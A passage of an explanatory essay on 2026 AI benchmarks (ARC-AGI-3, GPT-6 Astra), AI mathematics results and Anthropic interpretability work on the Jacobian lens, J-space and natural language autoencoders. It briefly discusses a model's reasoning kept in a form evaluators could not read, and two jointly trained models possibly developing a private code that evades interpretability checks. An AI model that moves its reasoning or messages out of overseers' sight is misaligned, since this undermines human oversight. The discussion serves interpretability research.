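| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Smaller models haven't caught up with larger ones. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model can be good at working out rules from examples and still be bad at discovering them by acting.

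ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* analyses the strongest version of GPT-6. On 96% of levels in the better of two set-ups, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. It used 51.7% fewer on average. Before releasing the test, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could finish the games.

Efficiency here means needing little experience, because computation between moves doesn't affect the score. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent. Training on similar games could explain part of the jump. The foundation kept the 55 games private to limit this,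 but it can't see what OpenAI trained on.

Even so, this is the best evidence so far against the view that a system needs designed symbols to learn new rules quickly. It counts less against Chollet's view, because he had already made an exception for models that search for a solution while they work.

### Astra's notation and its hidden state

Astra kept notes in its own shorthand as it played. One note, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", lists where to click to perform three operations, such as lengthening the mechanism with colour 14. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a three-step plan. In July, Claude Opus 5 had already put some of the games into algebraic form and written equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

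When Astra could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding paths, then added one for combat and another for handling moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. These programs resemble the library of reusable programs that Chollet recommends, except that a language model wrote them during the game.

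The notes fit Newell and Simon's definition of symbols quite well. "Rotate" designates a control, since Astra can use the note to operate it, and the expressions can be combined into plans. Nobody designed the notation, but it exists in text that Astra writes and reads back, much as a person uses pencil and paper. It therefore isn't evidence of similar symbols in the hidden layers.

Astra's score depended heavily on what it could keep between moves. In the standard set-up, it kept only the notes it wrote. In the other set-up, OpenAI's system also preserved Astra's reasoning from earlier moves, in a form the foundation couldn't read, and compacted long conversations to fit.

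| Reasoning effort | Visible notes only | Hidden reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

"Hidden" only means that the foundation couldn't see the reasoning, which might be ordinary text that OpenAI doesn't release. So the gap between the two set-ups doesn't show that a general intelligence needs more than readable notes can hold. The second set-up also handles long conversations differently, which could account for much of the gap. The bottom row supports this explanation. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%.

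The simplest explanation is that Astra does worse when it loses information, as a person would after forgetting everything except a page of notes. A fairer test of legibility would give the model the same information as readable text in one case and in a form only it can use in the other. Even with only visible notes, Astra scored about twice July's record.

### Mathematics and research

Models have also done very well in mathematics, which suggests that their skill is not limited to games. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong,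 December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

A long proof is full of the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks would struggle with, such as variables, statements inside other statements, and steps that hold for any object of a certain kind. A system that can produce such proofs must somehow handle roles reliably, but it can do part of this in the text it writes, using ordinary mathematical symbols.

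Models do less well at deciding what is worth finding out. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Kumar and colleagues predicted that fractured representations would do most harm in new research, and Epoch's results fit that prediction. But training that rewards answers a computer can check could also cause these weaknesses, and the mathematical discoveries fit the prediction badly.

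### Reading the words a model might say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that a small part of a language model's activations does much of the work in flexible reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found it with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. They built it as follows:

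1. Run the model on a text and take the vector at one position in a middle layer.
2. Use backpropagation to work out how a tiny change to each number in the vector would affect the final layer's vectors, both at that position and at every later one. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian.
3. Do this for many positions in 1,000 texts and average the results. This gives one table, J, for each layer.
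4. To read a new vector h from that layer, multiply it by J, then convert the result into a score for every token in the same way the model converts its final vector.

Suppose h has only two numbers. On average, adding 1 to the first raises the score for "spider" by 3, and adding 1 to the second raises the score for "rain" by 2. If h is (2, 1) and we ignore a rescaling step, "spider" scores 6 and "rain" scores 2. The lens then lists "spider" first, even if the word appears in neither the text nor the answer.

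In any one text, a change to h might raise the score for "eight" only because the question is about legs. Averaging over many texts shows what the vector tends to make the model say.

Each token has its own direction in every layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so adding up enough of these directions could produce any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore add only a few directions at once, usually no more than 25, and call the set of vectors they can build this way the J-space. The J-space part of the activations never accounts for more than 10% of their variation.

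### Swapping a spider for an ant

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows "spider". When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such a swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

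The direction for "spider" might already contain a little of "8", so the swap might have changed the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the animals took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number.

They also estimated the directions for such intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over texts that implied each concept. Only 10 to 15% of the variation in these directions lay in the J-space. Swapping that part changed the answer to the new one on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the J-space part fixed, the rate dropped to 6%. Swapping the remainder therefore seems to have worked mostly by changing the J-space part later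 in the network.

Another experiment comes closest to testing for variables. If "France" fills a slot that many operations can read, replacing it with "China" should give the right result for each operation. In one example, the same swap changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to fit China. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps gave the expected answer in 76, or in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. This supports the view that networks learn reusable fillers, but a mechanism that handled every filler the same way should succeed more than about half the time. The lens may explain some of the failures, since the model may represent small numbers along directions that don't match their words.

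### Fluent text without flexible reasoning

To find out what the model needs the J-space for, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest token directions at each position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for tokens the model was about to produce, so that the test wouldn't simply block its answers.

The model could still write fluently. At most positions in ordinary text, its predictions changed much less than on questions that needed an intermediate step. It could still judge whether a review was positive, answer multiple-choice questions and find an answer in a passage. But with the most extensive removal, its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell from near perfect to near zero. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets also became much worse, falling below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. When it continued ordinary text, it sometimes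 wrote something plausible but generic that missed what the passage was about.

On mathematics problems, the removal harmed performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in its written output. Astra's notes may help for a similar reason.

One piece of information can also play different roles in different tasks. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in good Spanish.

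This resembles Smolensky's distinction between consciously following rules and using intuition. Most of the activation, and most of the skill of producing fluent text, lies outside the part that can be translated into words with the lens, which supports the case for distributed functions. But multi-step reasoning depends on a small set of directions that people can name and that several operations can use, which is closer to what classicists expected. Training produced both in one network. The direction for "spider" is a mixture of many units, so no single unit has to stand for it.

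### Outside criticism

Anthropic invited several outside researchers to comment, including Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but regards the J-space as only an approximation of it. The lens has one direction per token, so it has no single direction for "twenty-two" if the model's vocabulary splits the number into two digits, even though the model may well have a concept for it.

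Nanda and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the results on several languages, but not those on poetry or arithmetic. For questions that need an intermediate fact, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate fact. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy. If "France" and "Paris" lie in related directions, a model may not need two separate steps to get from one to the other. The failures could also be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. Most of the evidence for the detailed claims still comes from Anthropic's own models.

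The same team found that Qwen's activations often pointed towards Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" when the model read an ambiguous sentence, such as a pun or a line of verse. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model miss puns more often. If this holds up, directions can represent a step the model is about to carry out, as well as the things it is reasoning about.

Other critics object to the name "global workspace". In neuroscience, a global workspace is a system that makes selected information available to the whole brain, and one theory identifies this with consciousness. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the writer Erik Hoel argues that a workspace theory is trivial if it is reduced to what a system can report. *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, which summarises Hoel's criticisms, adds that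 an older tool, the logit lens, already reveals much of the same structure. The logit lens applies the model's final step directly to the middle layers, without the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues agree, but find the logit lens less reliable in earlier layers.

Hoel's objection matters for claims about consciousness but much less for claims about abstraction. The researchers chose directions that correspond to words, which explains why people can read them. But they didn't choose those directions for their part in reasoning, so the experiments on spiders and countries could have failed.

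The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues note that activity in the J-space is "spiky", with a few strong values and many weak ones, as they would expect from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. They also ask for evidence that contents enter the workspace in an all-or-nothing way, as happens in the brain.

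Gurnee and colleagues added such a test after the first draft of that commentary. They blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ...". In early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. So the model turns a continuous mixture into something close to a choice between two symbols. This fits the view that networks learn symbol-like structure. It also fits Smolensky's claim that symbols are good approximations of what a network does, since the switch is not perfectly sharp.

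### Descriptions that rebuild an activation

The Jacobian lens returns a list of single words. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, introduced the natural language autoencoder, which returns whole descriptions. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text, and a second, the reconstructor, approximates the activation from that text alone. The text takes the place of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary items.

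Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers can only check the descriptions indirectly. In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a description scores well if the reconstructor can use it to rebuild the activation accurately, and training pushes the verbaliser towards such descriptions.

The two models train together, so they could develop a private code that this check would miss. If the verbaliser wrote "a text about dogs" for every recipe and "a text about boats" for every contract, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild the activations well from those phrases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations, but training doesn't directly reward them for being true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* examines the problem by starting some verbalisers from deliberately bad guesses, such as calling a recipe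 a text about dogs. It calls these guesses "implausible" instead of "false" because it has no independent way to find out what the activation means.

If an activation can be rebuilt accurately from a written description, that is evidence that ordinary language can carry much of the activation's information. This makes it less likely that activations are completely illegible, but it doesn't give each unit a meaning, because one description covers a whole vector. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. To test that, researchers could change one statement in a description, rebuild the activation from the edited text, put it back into the running model and see whether the answer changes to match.
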